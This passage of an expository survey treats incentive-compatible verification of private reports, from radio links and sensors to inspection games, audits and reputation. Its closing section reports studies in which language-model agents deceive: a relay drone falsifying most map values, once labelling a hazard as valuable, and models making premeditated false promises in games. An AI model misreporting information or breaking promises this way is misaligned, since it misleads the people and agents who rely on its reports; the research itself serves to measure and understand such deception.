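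Time is the tighter limit when devices move. A slowly moving receiver's report no longer matches its channel after 60 milliseconds. Testing ten links would take more than six times that long, so the first reports would be out of date before the last test. Testing two links could take 8 milliseconds.

More thorough checks take more time and energy. In the earlier example, catching a small lie took about a dozen multiple-pilots rounds. Running a dozen rounds for each of ten receivers would lengthen the stage to 2.6 seconds and raise the energy used to 39 millijoules per device. Rate detection also uses a lot of energy, since a device needs 15 millijoules to decode a neighbour's traffic for one second.

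Devices can save energy by sleeping through tests that don't involve them. With ten links, each device takes part in only 18 of the 180 tests and answers, so sleeping through the rest would save about 40 percent of its energy. But then a third link can't help settle disputes about the tests. The links could also save energy by checking only a random sample of reports.

### Whether Wu's method is cheaper

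Hoang and colleagues criticise the protocol for exchanging a lot of information, which they think could be a drawback in networks with limited energy. They consider Wu's way of dealing with liars simpler and easier to implement.

The message counts support this judgement when channels change quickly. In Wu's protocol, each link reports its own signal strength once per slot. The links don't need the cross gains because only one of them transmits at a time. Ten links therefore send ten reports per slot, while checking new gains with the full protocol would take 390 transmissions.

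When channels stay the same, Wu's protocol can end up using more messages than Etkin's, because Etkin's links verify their gains once while Wu's links report in every slot. With ten links, Wu's protocol catches up after 39 slots and 390 messages, which takes less than a twentieth of a second if a slot lasts one millisecond. With 50 links, it catches up after 199 slots. Wu points out that slots can be longer when channels change slowly, which makes the time spent on reports negligible. If ten reports take a tenth of a millisecond in total, they use 10 percent of a one-millisecond slot but only 0.1 percent of a slot that lasts a tenth of a second.

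The two methods also serve different purposes. Wu's links use payments or count wins instead of verifying one another's reports, and everyone can work out the payments or counts from messages the links already send. The method has low overhead partly because the difficulty lies instead in collecting the payments and knowing how the channels vary.

### How long to listen for intruders

Listening for intruders in Wu's protocol takes time away from transmission, but listening too briefly causes more false alarms and so more punishments.

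Wu balances these losses by choosing the listening share α that maximises a link's average payoff, using the payoff formula given earlier. Setting the formula's derivative to zero gives

r_C[1 − δ + Aξ(α)] + A[(1 − α)r_C − r_S]ξ′(α) = 0, with A = δ − δ^T.

As before, r_C and r_S are the payoffs from cooperative and selfish play, δ is the discount factor, ξ(α) is the probability of a false alarm, and cooperation resumes T slots after an alarm. The first term reflects the transmission time that a link loses by listening longer. The second reflects what it gains from having fewer false alarms, and it is negative because ξ falls as α rises. (The condition printed in the thesis has a slip in the first term. The version here follows from the payoff formula.)

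Wu plots the payoff for shares of up to 15 percent. The payoff rises and then falls as the share grows, but the thesis does not give the best share. One can calculate it for the symmetric two-link example, with a discount factor of 0.99, 1,000 samples per slot and a threshold of 1.2 times the noise power.

| Punishment | Best listening share | Average payoff at that share | Average payoff at a 10% share |
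|---|---|---|---|
| 5 slots | 9% | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| 149 slots | 19% | 2.89 | 2.65 |
| Permanent | 20% | 2.86 | 2.59 |

Harsh punishments make false alarms more damaging, so links that use them need about twice as much of each slot to avoid false alarms. These links still perform much worse than links that stop punishing after five slots.

The payoff formula assumes that nobody cheats, so it counts false alarms but not missed intruders. This makes it a poor guide for setting the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 times the noise power and a five-slot punishment, the best listening share falls to about 3 percent and the payoff rises to 3.67, but the detector would miss about half of the intruders that arrive at half the noise power. A designer therefore has to decide first which intruders the detector must catch, and then use the formula to choose the listening time.

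### The price of repeated challenges

A base station that uses Kim and Hu's challenges has to keep sending them, because it estimates each phone's channel from many rounds. Kim and Hu acknowledge that sending a full set of challenges in every slot causes significant overhead, and suggest sending sets less often when channels change slowly.

Their simulated network allows a rough estimate of the airtime needed. It has 30 quality levels above zero, and a two-millisecond slot carries between 137 bits at the lowest of these and 7,168 bits at the highest. If the base station sends a 20-bit challenge for each level at that level's usual data rate, one set takes about 70 percent of a slot. The three easiest challenges take up half of that time because the base station has to send them slowly enough for phones with very poor reception.

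| How often the base station sends a set | Share of capacity used | Time to collect 20 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Every slot | 70% | 0.04 seconds |
| Every 10 slots | 7% | 0.4 seconds |
| Every 50 slots | 1.4% | 2 seconds |
| Every 500 slots | 0.14% | 20 seconds |

Sending fewer sets weakens the defence when phones move. Somebody walking at 3 km/h covers about 33 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, far enough for the channel to fade and recover several times. The base station would then estimate the phone's typical channel quality but miss the brief peaks it is meant to use.

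The base station broadcasts the challenges, so their number doesn't grow with the number of phones, but the number of answers does. A phone that answers all 30 challenges returns 600 bits, compared with the five bits it needs to report its level. Ten phones that each answer all 30 in every slot would send 3 megabits per second in total.

If the base station only needs to check reports, it can send each phone a single challenge at the level the phone reported. A 20-bit challenge at level 15 takes about 0.6 percent of a slot. This would take much less time for a few phones, but the base station would lose the independent estimate that lets it select phones without accusing any of misreporting.

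### A test that adds no messages

Schmidt and López-Valcarce (2014), in *Detecting Misreporting Attacks to the Proportional Fair Scheduler*, object to challenges because of this overhead. They propose a test that uses only the reports the phones already send. A phone moves at a limited speed, which limits how fast its channel can change, so an honest phone's successive reports should be similar. An attacker's reports may change abruptly as it tries to win slots.

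The base station converts each phone's reports back into signal strengths and calculates the correlation between each value and the next over a window of recent reports. If the correlation falls below a threshold, it excludes the phone from the next slot. A standard model of radio fading predicts an honest phone's correlation as

J0(2π f v τ / c)²,

where f is the radio frequency, v the phone's speed, τ the time between reports, c the speed of light and J0 a Bessel function, which equals 1 at zero and at first falls as its argument grows. With a frequency of 2 gigahertz and a report every 1.1 milliseconds, the predicted correlation is about 0.93 at 30 km/h, 0.74 at 60 km/h and 0.40 at 100 km/h. The test is therefore less reliable for fast phones, whose honest reports also vary a lot. Schmidt and López-Valcarce set the threshold for the highest speed they expect, which keeps false alarms within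 the chosen limit for slower phones.

In a simulated cell with 50 phones, five worked together, raising their reports and switching cells as in the earlier attack on this kind of scheduler. Without protection, the attackers took about 99 percent of the slots. With a window of 150 reports (about a sixth of a second), the test detected 95 percent of attacks at speeds of up to 60 km/h and had a false alarm rate of 2 percent. In a more realistic simulation with phones moving at various speeds around 40 km/h, honest phones kept over 94 percent of the slots.

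The test saves messages by checking for only one kind of lie. Multiplying every report by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged, so a phone that always doubles its claimed signal strength passes. This matters little under proportional fair scheduling, because exaggerating also raises the average by which the scheduler divides the phone's reports. If the scheduler instead picks the phone with the strongest report, the same lie benefits the phone and the test doesn't catch it. An attacker could also change its reports more smoothly. Schmidt and López-Valcarce find that attackers who start from a higher average after changing cells are harder to distinguish from honest phones but do less damage.

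### When the private measurement is the battery level

Battery-powered sensors may have to report how much energy they have left, and checking those reports affects that amount. Hoang and colleagues describe a network in which sensors report their energy level and the number of data packets they have waiting. A data centre gives each time slot to the sensor with the highest combined state. Sensors can exaggerate to win more slots. If the others detect this, all the sensors report the highest possible state for a fixed number of slots before they cooperate again. During this punishment, the data centre can't tell which sensors have energy to spare, so it may choose ones that are nearly empty.

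In other networks, devices can gain by lying in the opposite direction. In a clustered network, nearby devices send their data through one of them, the cluster head, which uses more energy than the rest. Hoang and colleagues report that devices may therefore hide their true information to avoid being chosen. They could, for example, understate their battery level.

For example, suppose sensors A and B have 80 and 30 joules left, and that the head uses 1 joule an hour and the other sensor 0.1. If A serves as head about 78 percent of the time, both batteries last 100 hours. If A reports having only 30 joules, each sensor serves as head half the time, and B's battery runs out after about 55 hours, when A still has 50 joules. Even if A serves as head from then on, its battery lasts about 105 hours in total, which is about five hours longer than if it had reported truthfully, while B's battery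 life is about 45 hours shorter.

The radio checks don't transfer well to battery levels. A sensor with plenty of energy can pretend it lacks the energy for a demanding task, just as a receiver with a good channel can deliberately fail a test message. A sensor that exaggerates its battery level could pass a short test, because even a nearly empty battery can power a few messages. A longer test would be more convincing, but it would waste energy and might empty an honest sensor's battery.

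Neighbours could instead add up the energy they see a sensor spend. If it reports having 10 joules and then spends more than that, either its report was false or it has recharged. This check is slow, because at 15 microjoules per message and one message per second, a sensor would need almost eight days to spend 10 joules on transmission. A sensor with a solar panel could also claim to have recharged, and its neighbours might be unable to check.

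The sensors could do without reports by taking turns as cluster head, regardless of battery level. In the example, this gives the same result as A's lie, so B still runs out after 55 hours. Checking the reports is worthwhile only if it uses less energy than the better division of work saves.

### Whether taking part is worth the energy

An honest agent may also stay silent because reporting uses too much energy. Hoang and colleagues model devices that can share what they detect about a licensed user's transmissions. Sharing brings a benefit b and uses an amount of energy c. The devices never cooperate if b is less than c, but they can if b is greater than c and they interact for enough rounds. The benefit has to be larger when some reports get lost in transmission, because devices may then receive nothing in return for the energy they use.

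A system can add only so much checking before devices have no reason to take part. If sharing brings each device 5 units of benefit for every 3 units of energy, checks that use another 2 units cancel out the net benefit, even if they catch every lie.

The cost of a check can itself encourage honesty. *Costly Measurements to Incentivize Spectrum Sharing* studies bands held by government and scientific users, who often can't legally give up spectrum for money. It proposes a mechanism that encourages truthful reports through measurements that may be costly, instead of payments. A cost can discourage false claims if it falls more heavily on those who make them, or if they have less to gain. For example, if claiming a need for the band triggers a measurement that costs the claimant 2 units, a user who values the band at 5 will still claim it, but one who values it at 1 won't. Unlike a payment,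 the energy used for the measurement benefits nobody else.

### Why accepting more reports can invite more lies

Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, show that a receiver can do better by deliberately ignoring part of the sender's capacity to communicate. In their model, the receiver announces in advance how it will interpret each message. The sender knows the truth and picks the message whose interpretation it likes best, so each interpretation the receiver allows is also a possible lie.

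Suppose a phone has a weak, medium or strong channel. It gains if it overstates its channel by one level, but loses if it overstates it by two, because the data then arrives too fast for it to decode. It also loses if it understates its channel.

| True channel | If the base station accepts all three reports | If it accepts only "weak" and "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reports "medium" | Reports "weak" |
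| Medium | Reports "strong" | Reports "strong" |
| Strong | Reports "strong" | Reports "strong" |

With three possible reports, the base station identifies only the strong channel correctly. With two, it identifies both the weak and the strong channel, because a phone with a weak channel can no longer send the false report it would have chosen. If the base station accepted only one report, it would again be right in only one case. Vora and Kulkarni call this trade-off the receiver's dilemma.

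The boy who cried wolf illustrates the model. He enjoys false alarms but wants the villagers to believe him when a wolf comes. Suppose he reports on ten days at a time, each day has a 20 percent chance of a wolf, a false alarm is worth 1 to him and hiding a real wolf is worth −3. If the villagers accept any report, he claims a wolf every day.

Suppose the villagers accept only reports with exactly two wolves and treat any other report as one fixed two-wolf report. If there were two wolves, the boy tells the truth, because he could add a false alarm only by hiding a real wolf. The villagers therefore get the complete record right about 30 percent of the time. If they also accept reports with three wolves, the boy adds a false alarm whenever there were two. The villagers are then right only when there were three, which is about 20 percent of the time.

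The rule resembles a quota. It works better over long periods because the proportion of days with wolves is then usually close to 20 percent, and the boy has to misreport only a small share of the days. Vora and Kulkarni (2023), in *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, prove that a receiver can use such a rule to make the probability of a substantial error approach zero if the sender's payoffs meet a certain condition. With only two possible symbols, such as wolf and no wolf, the condition is also necessary for recovering the record without distortion, and if it fails, the probability of error approaches one whatever rule the receiver chooses.

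The "rate" in these results measures how many different records the receiver can recover correctly, rather than the speed of the channel. In the wolf example, an efficient code needs about 0.72 bits per day to describe the truth, while a yes-or-no message can carry one bit. The receiver could use any rate between these limits if the sender were honest, but with a strategic sender the highest reliable rate is generally below the channel's capacity. The 2020 paper finds a similar limit on how much receivers can learn if they tolerate no errors, set by either the noise in the channel or the sender's incentives, whichever is more restrictive. Once incentives are the limit, using more energy to make the channel clearer doesn't help.

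The receiver needs to know the sender's payoffs to choose the right rule, and it has to keep to that rule even when that means misreading some honest reports. In the phone example, the base station has to treat every medium channel as strong, so it will sometimes send data too fast.

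## Random inspection

Agents that can't check every report can check some at random, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones. The fewer checks there are, the larger the penalty for a detected lie has to be.

### How few checks are enough

Suppose an agent gains g from a lie that goes unnoticed. An inspector checks each report with probability q, and a check exposes a lie with probability d. A liar that the check exposes loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. Lying therefore brings g with probability 1 − qd and −F with probability qd, while an honest report brings 0. Lying does not pay if

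(1 − qd)g − qdF ≤ 0, or equivalently q·d·(g + F) ≥ g.

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 9 and a check that never misses, checking one report in ten is enough. If the check misses a fifth of lies (d = 0.8), the inspector has to check one report in eight. The earlier condition for the verification stage, p ≥ (L − C)/(L − P), is the same condition with p = qd, g = L − C and F = C − P.

If caught liars lose only what they gained by lying, the inspector has to check every report, and even that won't deter lying if checks sometimes miss. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 would reduce the checks from one in ten reports to one in a hundred, but it wouldn't protect honest agents from false alarms. Suppose d is 0.8 and a check wrongly condemns an honest agent 5 percent of the time. With a penalty of 9, the inspector has to check about 13 percent of reports, and an honest agent loses an average of 0.06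 per report to false alarms. With a penalty of 99, the inspector has to check only 1.3 percent, but an honest agent loses an average of 0.07, with losses that are rarer but much larger.

### Lost cooperation as the penalty

Links in an unlicensed band can't fine one another, but they can stop cooperating. The penalty is then the value of the cooperation that the liar loses. Under permanent punishment, that is

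F = δ(C − P)/(1 − δ),

where C and P are the rates from cooperation and punishment and δ is the discount factor.

In the symmetric example with power 100, a link that understates its direct gain gets 4.87 instead of 3.83, so g is 1.04. Under full-spread, it loses 1.55 per round. Suppose the links report their gains every round, and a neighbour measures the suspect's data rate in randomly chosen rounds. The liar keeps what it gained in the round when the neighbour catches it, so the condition becomes q·d·F ≥ g. The table assumes that the measurement never misses a lie.

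| Discount factor and punishment | Penalty F | Share of rounds to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, permanent | 1.55 | 67% |
| 0.9, three rounds | 3.78 | 28% |
| 0.9, permanent | 13.95 | 7.5% |
| 0.99, permanent | 153 | 0.7% |

Patient links need very few checks, but occasional checks won't deter a link that is about to leave the band or can return under a new name, because it has little future cooperation to lose.

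### Lying until caught

A penalty too weak to make agents honest can still affect when they lie. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies households with solar panels that pay for the electricity they report using. The meter shows only consumption minus production, so households can often underreport their consumption. At random times the meter reveals a household's full consumption, which the household must then report. Since true consumption stays constant, the electricity company charges a penalty of r times the change between consecutive reports.

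Suppose a household uses 1 unit in each of ten rounds, and the meter reveals all of that usage half the time and none otherwise. The table shows the household's expected total payment.

| Penalty rate r | Always honest | Lies until caught, then honest | Lies whenever the meter allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.25 | 7.25 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 9.75 | 11.75 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 10.25 | 16.25 |

With the middle rate, the household does best to lie until the meter first exposes it and then be honest. A household that has reported zero from the start pays the penalty only once, when the meter reveals its consumption. If it lied again after that, it would pay once when its report dropped and probably again when the report rose. If the meter reveals the truth with probability p, a rate of about 1/(2p) therefore stops households from going back to lying, but a rate of about 1/p is needed to stop them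 from starting.

Wu and colleagues prove that the minimum rate for complete honesty over T rounds is

r = (1 − (1 − p)^T) / (p − p(1 − p)^(T−1)).

For p = 0.5, this is 3 in a two-round game and just over 2 in a ten-round game. Honesty is easier to enforce in a longer game because a liar is more likely to be exposed. If the meter can show any fraction of the household's consumption, no finite rate makes the household completely honest, since the meter may never show the exact figure, but the company can still get reports close to the truth. If every fraction is equally likely, a rate of about 5 is enough in a long game to make households report at least 80 percent of what they use.

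### Why the inspector stops checking

So far the inspector has carried out the checks as announced. But if the threat of checks keeps everyone honest, the checks find nothing. An inspector that has to use its own resources on them would rather stop, and then agents can gain by lying again.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. A check reduces the inspector's payoff by c, and an undetected lie reduces it by h. A check always exposes a lie in time to prevent the harm from it. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the inspector's second.

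| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Agent lies | −F, −c | g, −h |

If h is greater than c, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The inspector would stop checking an honest agent, the agent would then start lying, the inspector would start checking again, and the agent would go back to honesty. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. The agent is indifferent when the inspector checks with probability

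q = g/(g + F),

which is the lowest rate that satisfies the inspection condition. The inspector is indifferent when the agent lies with probability c/h, because the expected harm from not checking then equals the cost of a check.

With g = 1, F = 9, c = 1 and h = 5, the inspector checks 10 percent of reports and 20 percent of reports are false. Raising the penalty F to 99 reduces the checks to 1 percent of reports. The share of false reports stays at 20 percent because it depends only on the inspector's own costs, so halving the cost of a check, c, would reduce it to 10 percent.

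The inspector loses 1 per report on average, the same as if it checked every report. If it could commit to checking slightly more than 10 percent of reports, the agent would report honestly and the inspector would lose only about 0.1 per report.

*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) finds the same difficulty when there are many possible reports. In its model, a sender knows a value, such as the quality of a product, and wants the receiver to think it is high. The receiver can pay to learn whether a claim is false but can't commit to doing so. Checks help the receiver only if some lying remains, because the receiver would never check if every claim were true.

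When all values are equally likely, the equilibrium that is best for the receiver has three groups of senders. Senders with high values state them exactly, senders with low values falsely claim the same high values, and senders in the middle make a vague but true claim. The receiver checks exact claims at random and never checks vague ones. The information from the checks is worth only as much as they cost, but the receiver still gains overall because the risk of exposure keeps the middle group from exaggerating.

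A check can deter lying more if it reveals only whether a claim is false, and not the true value. If the check reveals the true value, the receiver treats a sender caught lying as it would have if the sender had been honest, so the sender loses nothing by lying. If it reveals only that the claim was false, the receiver assumes that the sender's value is low, which makes lying risky for a sender with a middling value. Sadakane and Tam find that, at the same cost per check, the receiver is better off with the less informative one.

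### The verifier's dilemma

The problem gets worse when the inspector works for someone else, because such an inspector can claim to have made a check it skipped. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) studies this problem in blockchains, which are shared records that no central authority runs. Participants called provers submit work, such as the training of a machine-learning model, and others called verifiers get paid to check it.

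The verifier's dilemma is that a system secure enough to deter cheating gives verifiers no reason to check. They can save the effort by always reporting success, and once they all do, provers can cheat safely. Zhao and colleagues assume that checking costs something, verifiers report only success or failure, and honest work always passes. They prove that under these conditions no payment rule has an equilibrium in which all provers and verifiers are always honest. When all the work is honest, a lazy verifier sends the same reports as a careful one, so no rule can pay the careful one more. Fines for approving bad work can reduce cheating but not eliminate it.

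One remedy is to plant marked items, called flags, among the submissions. A verifier that doesn't check the submissions will miss the flags. If 5 percent of submissions contain a flag and each check costs 1 unit, a reward of at least 20 units per flag covers the cost of checking. The operator of a radio network could similarly tell one link to exceed its assigned rate now and then, since a neighbour that reports nothing unusual probably hasn't listened.

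Flags work against lazy verifiers, but someone still has to judge the reports of malicious ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine flags with payments that depend on how a verifier's report compares with the other verifiers' reports. They show that suitable payments exist in all but degenerate cases. If the other verifiers are honest, an honest verifier at least covers its costs, and one that misreports or hasn't checked can't expect a profit. They also design the payments to withstand some collusion.

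### Agreeing on the checks in advance

An inspector that can commit to a rule avoids the dilemma. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers contracts between an investor and a firm whose income the investor can observe only through an audit. The investor and the firm agree in advance when an audit will take place and how much the firm will pay.

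Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the firm's income, because the firm would then report whichever figure led to the lowest payment. Among contracts without random audits, the best resembles ordinary debt. The firm either pays a fixed sum or declares that its income is too low and goes through an audit.

Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose the firm earns either 10 or 4, and should pay 6 if it earns 10 and 2 if it earns 4. A firm that earns 10 keeps 4 if it is honest and 8 if it claims 4 and isn't audited. If an audit leaves a liar with nothing, auditing half of the low claims is enough to remove the gain from lying. A firm that dislikes risk needs fewer audits. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it keeps, about 29 percent is enough. If ruin is bad enough, the audit rate can be arbitrarily close to zero, but not zero.

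Every low claim is true under such a contract, so the investor would like to cancel each audit when it is due. Townsend assumes that a machine known to both sides selects audits with the agreed probabilities. Radio links could similarly use a shared random number, as long as nobody can predict or influence it.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, extend the idea to several agents who all want the same prize, such as a research grant. Each knows how much good it would do with the prize. The planner can check claims at a cost but can't charge money. They prove that it is optimal for the planner to name a favoured agent and set a threshold. If no other agent's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favoured agent gets the prize without a check. Otherwise the planner checks the agent with the highest claimed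 value minus checking cost, who may be the favoured agent, and awards it the prize if the claim is true.

Suppose two agents have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The best threshold is √(2 × 0.08) − 0.08 = 0.32, so the favoured agent wins without a check whenever the other claims less than 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.4.

| Planner's rule | How often it checks | Average value after costs |
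|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0% | 0.50 |
| Always check the highest claim | 100% | 0.59 |
| Favoured agent with the best threshold | 60% | 0.61 |

The planner doesn't check winners at random. An agent that would get nothing by being honest has nothing to lose by lying, so F is zero and the inspection condition requires a check every time. The favoured agent has no reason to lie, because its report makes no difference when the other claims are low, and the planner checks it if it wins in any other case. The planner does best to favour an agent that is expensive to check or whose value is fairly predictable.

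*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies how to award a prize when the winner faces a limited penalty if its claim proves false. When there are many agents, the best rule is to draw the winner at random from a shortlist that includes every agent above a threshold and a fraction of those below it. An honest agent below the threshold then has some chance of winning, which reduces what it could gain by lying.

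### Checking high claims more often

The inspection rate can also depend on the report, because larger exaggerations bring larger gains. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porath (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, use the example of a home exam where students report their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the examiner can retest some of them. The examiner sets a cutoff γ and gives everyone who reports γ or less a grade of γ without a retest. A student who reports a higher score t takes a retest with probability

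(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

and a liar gets −ξ, the lowest grade the rules allow. This is the inspection condition for a check that never misses. A lie that succeeds gains a weak student t − γ compared with the safe grade, and a lie that fails costs γ + ξ.

With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades, the examiner retests 17 percent of students who report 0.6 and half of those who report 1. Every honest student above the cutoff gets the right grade, but students below it get more than they deserve. A higher cutoff means fewer retests and more overgrading. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule improves on this trade-off among rules that make honesty every student's best choice and never give an honest student less than the true score.

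When the rule was applied to the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, retesting 20 percent of students was enough to keep average overgrading below 5 percent of the grade. With American incomes from 2013, auditing 30 percent of taxpayers was enough to tax everyone correctly, if tax cheats lost their whole income. Capping the tax rate at 25 percent reduced the share of taxpayers audited to 14.6 percent, with little average error.

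Imperfect retests make the problem much harder, because an honest student may have a bad day. Meir and colleagues then replace the fixed punishment with a grade that rises steadily with the retest score. In the simplest version, the chance of a retest equals the reported score. A student without a retest gets the reported score plus 0.25, and a student who scores s in the retest gets 2s − 0.75. A student with an average score of t who reports x can therefore expect

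0.25 + 2tx − x²,

which is highest when x equals t. If scores are evenly spread, the examiner retests half the students and overgrades by 0.083 on average. With perfect retests and the same lowest grade, the cutoff rule would need to retest only 11 percent for the same amount of overgrading.

### Reputation

*A Reputation-Based Contract for Repeated Crowdsensing with Costly Verification* (Dobakhshari, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies an operator that pays a sensor for measurements over two periods. The sensor can skip the work and claim full effort, and the operator can pay to verify the claim. In the only equilibrium without random choices, the sensor does no work and lies about it, and the operator neither verifies nor pays.

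If the operator pays for each period separately, its best offer just covers the sensor's effort. An honest sensor then makes no profit and has nothing to lose by lying, so the operator has to verify every report. Under the reputation contract, part of the second payment depends on the sensor's record in the first period.

Suppose full effort costs 1, verification costs 0.2, the discount factor is 0.9 and half of the second payment depends on the first period. In the first period, the operator verifies 34 percent of the time instead of always, and the sensor is honest 93 percent of the time instead of 80. But an honest first report now earns the sensor 2.9 in total for work that costs it 1. Dobakhshari and colleagues prove that the operator ends up worse off than without reputation if verification is cheap enough compared with the sensor's effort. The operator has to pay the sensor enough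 that it has something to lose by misbehaving. Links that share a band already have something to lose, because they both benefit from cooperating.

An inspector may also care about its own reputation. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies an inspector whose checks are public and a sender whose lies stay hidden unless a check exposes them. The sender may be a type that never lies, and the inspector may be a type that always checks. Each check that finds the sender told the truth makes the inspector more confident in the sender. It also makes the sender more wary of the inspector, so the inspector has a reason to check even when it expects to find no lie.

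The inspector checks only when its belief in the sender's honesty is below a cutoff. Suppose it starts out 50 percent sure that the sender never lies, and the other type of sender lies 30 percent of the time. Four clean checks would raise its confidence to 59, 67, 74 and then 81 percent, so with a cutoff of 80 percent it would stop checking after the fourth. If a check exposes a lie, the relationship ends, but Lukyanov shows that a limited period of punishment can support the same cutoffs.

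In a simplified version of the model, the sender is indifferent between honesty and lying when the probability of a check is (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the discount factor. For δ = 0.9, this is 11 percent. The inspection condition gives the same probability if an exposed liar keeps its latest gain but loses future benefits worth δ/(1 − δ) times that gain.

The cutoff reduces the number of checks, but a dishonest agent could behave well until the checks stop and then start lying. The inspector wouldn't find out, because it updates its belief only when it checks. A base station using this rule would be safer if it kept checking trusted phones at the low rate the inspection condition requires.

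### When cheaper checks leave people worse informed

Cheaper checks should reduce lying, but they can also change how much information agents provide. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* by Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), a sender wants an audience to accept a proposal that may be good or bad. The sender, who doesn't lie, chooses how informative a public test of the proposal should be, and more informative tests cost the sender more. Each member of the audience sees the result and can then pay to learn whether the proposal is good.

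Suppose the proposal has a 10 percent chance of being good, and people accept it if they think the chance is at least 50 percent. They lose 1 if they decide wrongly. The table shows what happens in one case of the model when the average cost of a check halves.

| | Average check costs 0.50 | Average check costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | Identifies the proposal as bad 80% of the time, otherwise leaves an even chance | None |
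| How often a person checks | 10% | 20% |
| How often a person ends up certain | 90% | 20% |
| Average loss from mistakes and checks | 0.075 | 0.090 |

People check twice as often but know much less, because the sender no longer pays for a public test. The sender is also worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that this can happen for any initial chance below 50 percent, but only within a certain range of costs. Elsewhere in the model, cheaper checks lead the sender to reveal more. The result applies to agents that can choose how much to reveal, not to links that have to report every gain.

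## Language-model agents that misreport what they alone have seen

Unlike a radio link, which sends deliberately false values only if somebody has set it up to, an agent built on a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) chooses its own words. It may therefore send a false value without being told to lie. Researchers test for this by giving one agent information that the others lack and a reason to distort it.

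### A relay that alone sees the map

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated two drones exploring a grid. Each cell has a hidden value of −1 (a hazard), 0, 1 or 2. Each round, a coordinator sends drone 1 a list of four cells with their true values. Drone 1 passes the list on to drone 2, which has no other source. Drone 2 picks a cell, drone 1 picks one of the others, and each scores the true value of its own cell.

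Each drone puts the team's total score first and its own score second. The team does best if the drones take the two most valuable cells, whichever drone gets which. Since drone 1 picks last, it would usually get the second-best cell if its list were honest. It can keep the best one for itself by making another cell look better.

The researchers compared every value that drone 1 passed on with the true value. Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values (56 percent) were false. The share per run ranged from 37.5 to 75 percent. Drone 1 most often reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

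| Round | Drone 2's cell: reported value | True value | Drone 1's cell: reported value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Drone 1 scored 8 and drone 2 scored 4. With true values, drone 2 would have taken the best cell each time and the scores would have been reversed. The team would have scored 12 either way, so these lies were compatible with the drones' first goal. In the last round, however, drone 1 also described a hazard as worth 1, and the team would have lost points if drone 2 had gone there.

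Some of the 72 false values may be mistakes, because language models can copy numbers wrongly. All eight runs used the same payoffs, so there is no comparison run in which the agents had no motive to misreport. Copying errors would be unlikely to favour drone 1 four times in a row, as happened in the published run, but that run may be one of the clearest.

### False measurements and false promises

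Drone 1 misreports a fact that is already settled, but agents can also mislead others about what they will do. A radio link can send a false measurement by understating its direct gain, or make a false promise by agreeing to stay in its half of the band and then transmitting in the other half.

Detecting a false promise takes different evidence from detecting a false measurement report. Anyone who can observe the action can compare it with the promise, but a broken promise isn't always a lie, because the agent may have changed its mind. A reported measurement is already true or false when the agent sends it, but the other agents may never find out which.

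*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates planned lies from changes of mind. In each round, an agent first writes a private plan that includes its intended action. It then makes a public announcement, hears the others' announcements and acts. The researchers count a lie as premeditated if the plan already contains the action that breaks the promise. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with five agents and ten rounds per game.

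How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7 percent of the time in a game where diners split the bill and gain by ordering expensive dishes, but only 15.3 percent of the time in a game where everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent and Llama from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90 percent of the breaches were premeditated, but only 4.5 percent were when GPT-5.2 played a game in which one agent has to volunteer for a task that lowers its own reward. The plan is text that the model generates, so it may not reflect what produced the action.

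Breaking a promise doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2 agents, who promised cheap orders and chose expensive ones.

Some agents became more honest after the others had seen what they did. All the Claude agents broke their promises in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6 percent did in the second and 12 to 28 percent in later rounds. No rule penalised broken promises, but each agent rated the others' trustworthiness after every round. A drone that misreports a cell gets no such response unless somebody discovers the cell's true value.

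When one Llama agent played the restaurant game with four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points and they averaged 2.62. It behaved as though the Claude agents' announcements were binding, but the Claude agents didn't treat them that way.

### How lying varies with incentives and roles

An agent's assigned persona can affect its honesty as much as the game does. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents exchange messages before deciding whether to cooperate. Agents with a benevolent persona never broke a promise to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1 percent of their promises and deceptive agents broke 84 percent. The deceptive agents' messages carried almost no information about their next action (0.02 bits, compared with about half a bit for the other two personas).

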